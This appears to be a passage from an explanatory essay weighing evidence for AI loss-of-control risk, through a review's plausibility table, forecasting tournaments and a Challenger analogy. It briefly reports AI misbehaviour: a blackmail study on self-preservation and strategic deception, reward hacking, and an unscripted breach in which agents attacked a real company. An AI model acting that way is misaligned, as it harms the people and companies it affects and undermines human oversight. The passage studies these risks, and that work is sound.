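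Uuk and colleagues applied this kind of scrutiny to experiments in a review that judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They listed eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. For each study of a property, three of the researchers asked whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They then considered how stricter or more generous scoring would change the verdicts. The label "speculative" means that the evidence was very poor or conflicting.

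| Property | Strict | Their own scoring | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Reward hacking, self-preservation, persuasion, pursuing the wrong goal | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
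| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and whether it is in a test) | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

Anthropic's blackmail study supplied evidence on agency, self-preservation and strategic deception, three of the eight properties. One striking experiment can therefore support several parts of an argument, and its weaknesses affect all of them. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours dramatic results. They argue that this makes their caution more convincing, because even a selection tilted towards alarming findings produced only weak support.

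The breach happened too late for the review to cover. It provides some of what the experiments lacked, because nobody scripted it and the agents attacked a real company. It is particularly relevant to *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a system is scored. But the usual safeguards were off, so the breach does not show how often ordinary agents behave like this. Nor does it show whether an AI system could keep people from regaining control, since people could still end the attack.

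### Dangers without a precedent

Some critics would object that cases like these are a poor guide to the worst dangers, such as human extinction, because those have no precedent. Uuk and colleagues point out that the most severe losses of control might go undetected or be impossible to recover from, and that researchers can't responsibly create realistic versions of the most dangerous behaviour. A person who waits for a clear case may wait too long, and a long record without a disaster may be falsely reassuring.

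The best reply is that a new kind of disaster can have familiar causes. Before the Challenger accident, space shuttles had flown 24 missions without losing a crew, so anyone who only counted disasters had no reason for concern. But engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after several of those flights, and a failed seal later destroyed Challenger. For people who looked at how the rockets worked, the earlier flights provided good evidence about an unprecedented accident.

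*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accepts that nobody can directly test a forecaster's calibration on human-level AI, but it recommends tournaments about events in the next six to 24 months so that people can give more weight to forecasters who do well. In a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, some forecasters and methods were much more accurate than others. Organisers could ask forecasters how many companies will report unauthorised access by their own models in the next year, or whether agents will get around a particular type of control.

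This reply has limits. The same paper says that extending these methods to distant events is an unsolved problem, and someone who predicts next year's incidents well may have no special insight into superintelligence. Uuk and colleagues call their findings "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling", because more capable systems may behave in ways that current ones can't. Challenger's seals had survived every earlier launch, but none of those launches had been as cold. Engineers needed a theory of how cold affects rubber, as well as the record of past flights, to see why the next flight might be different.
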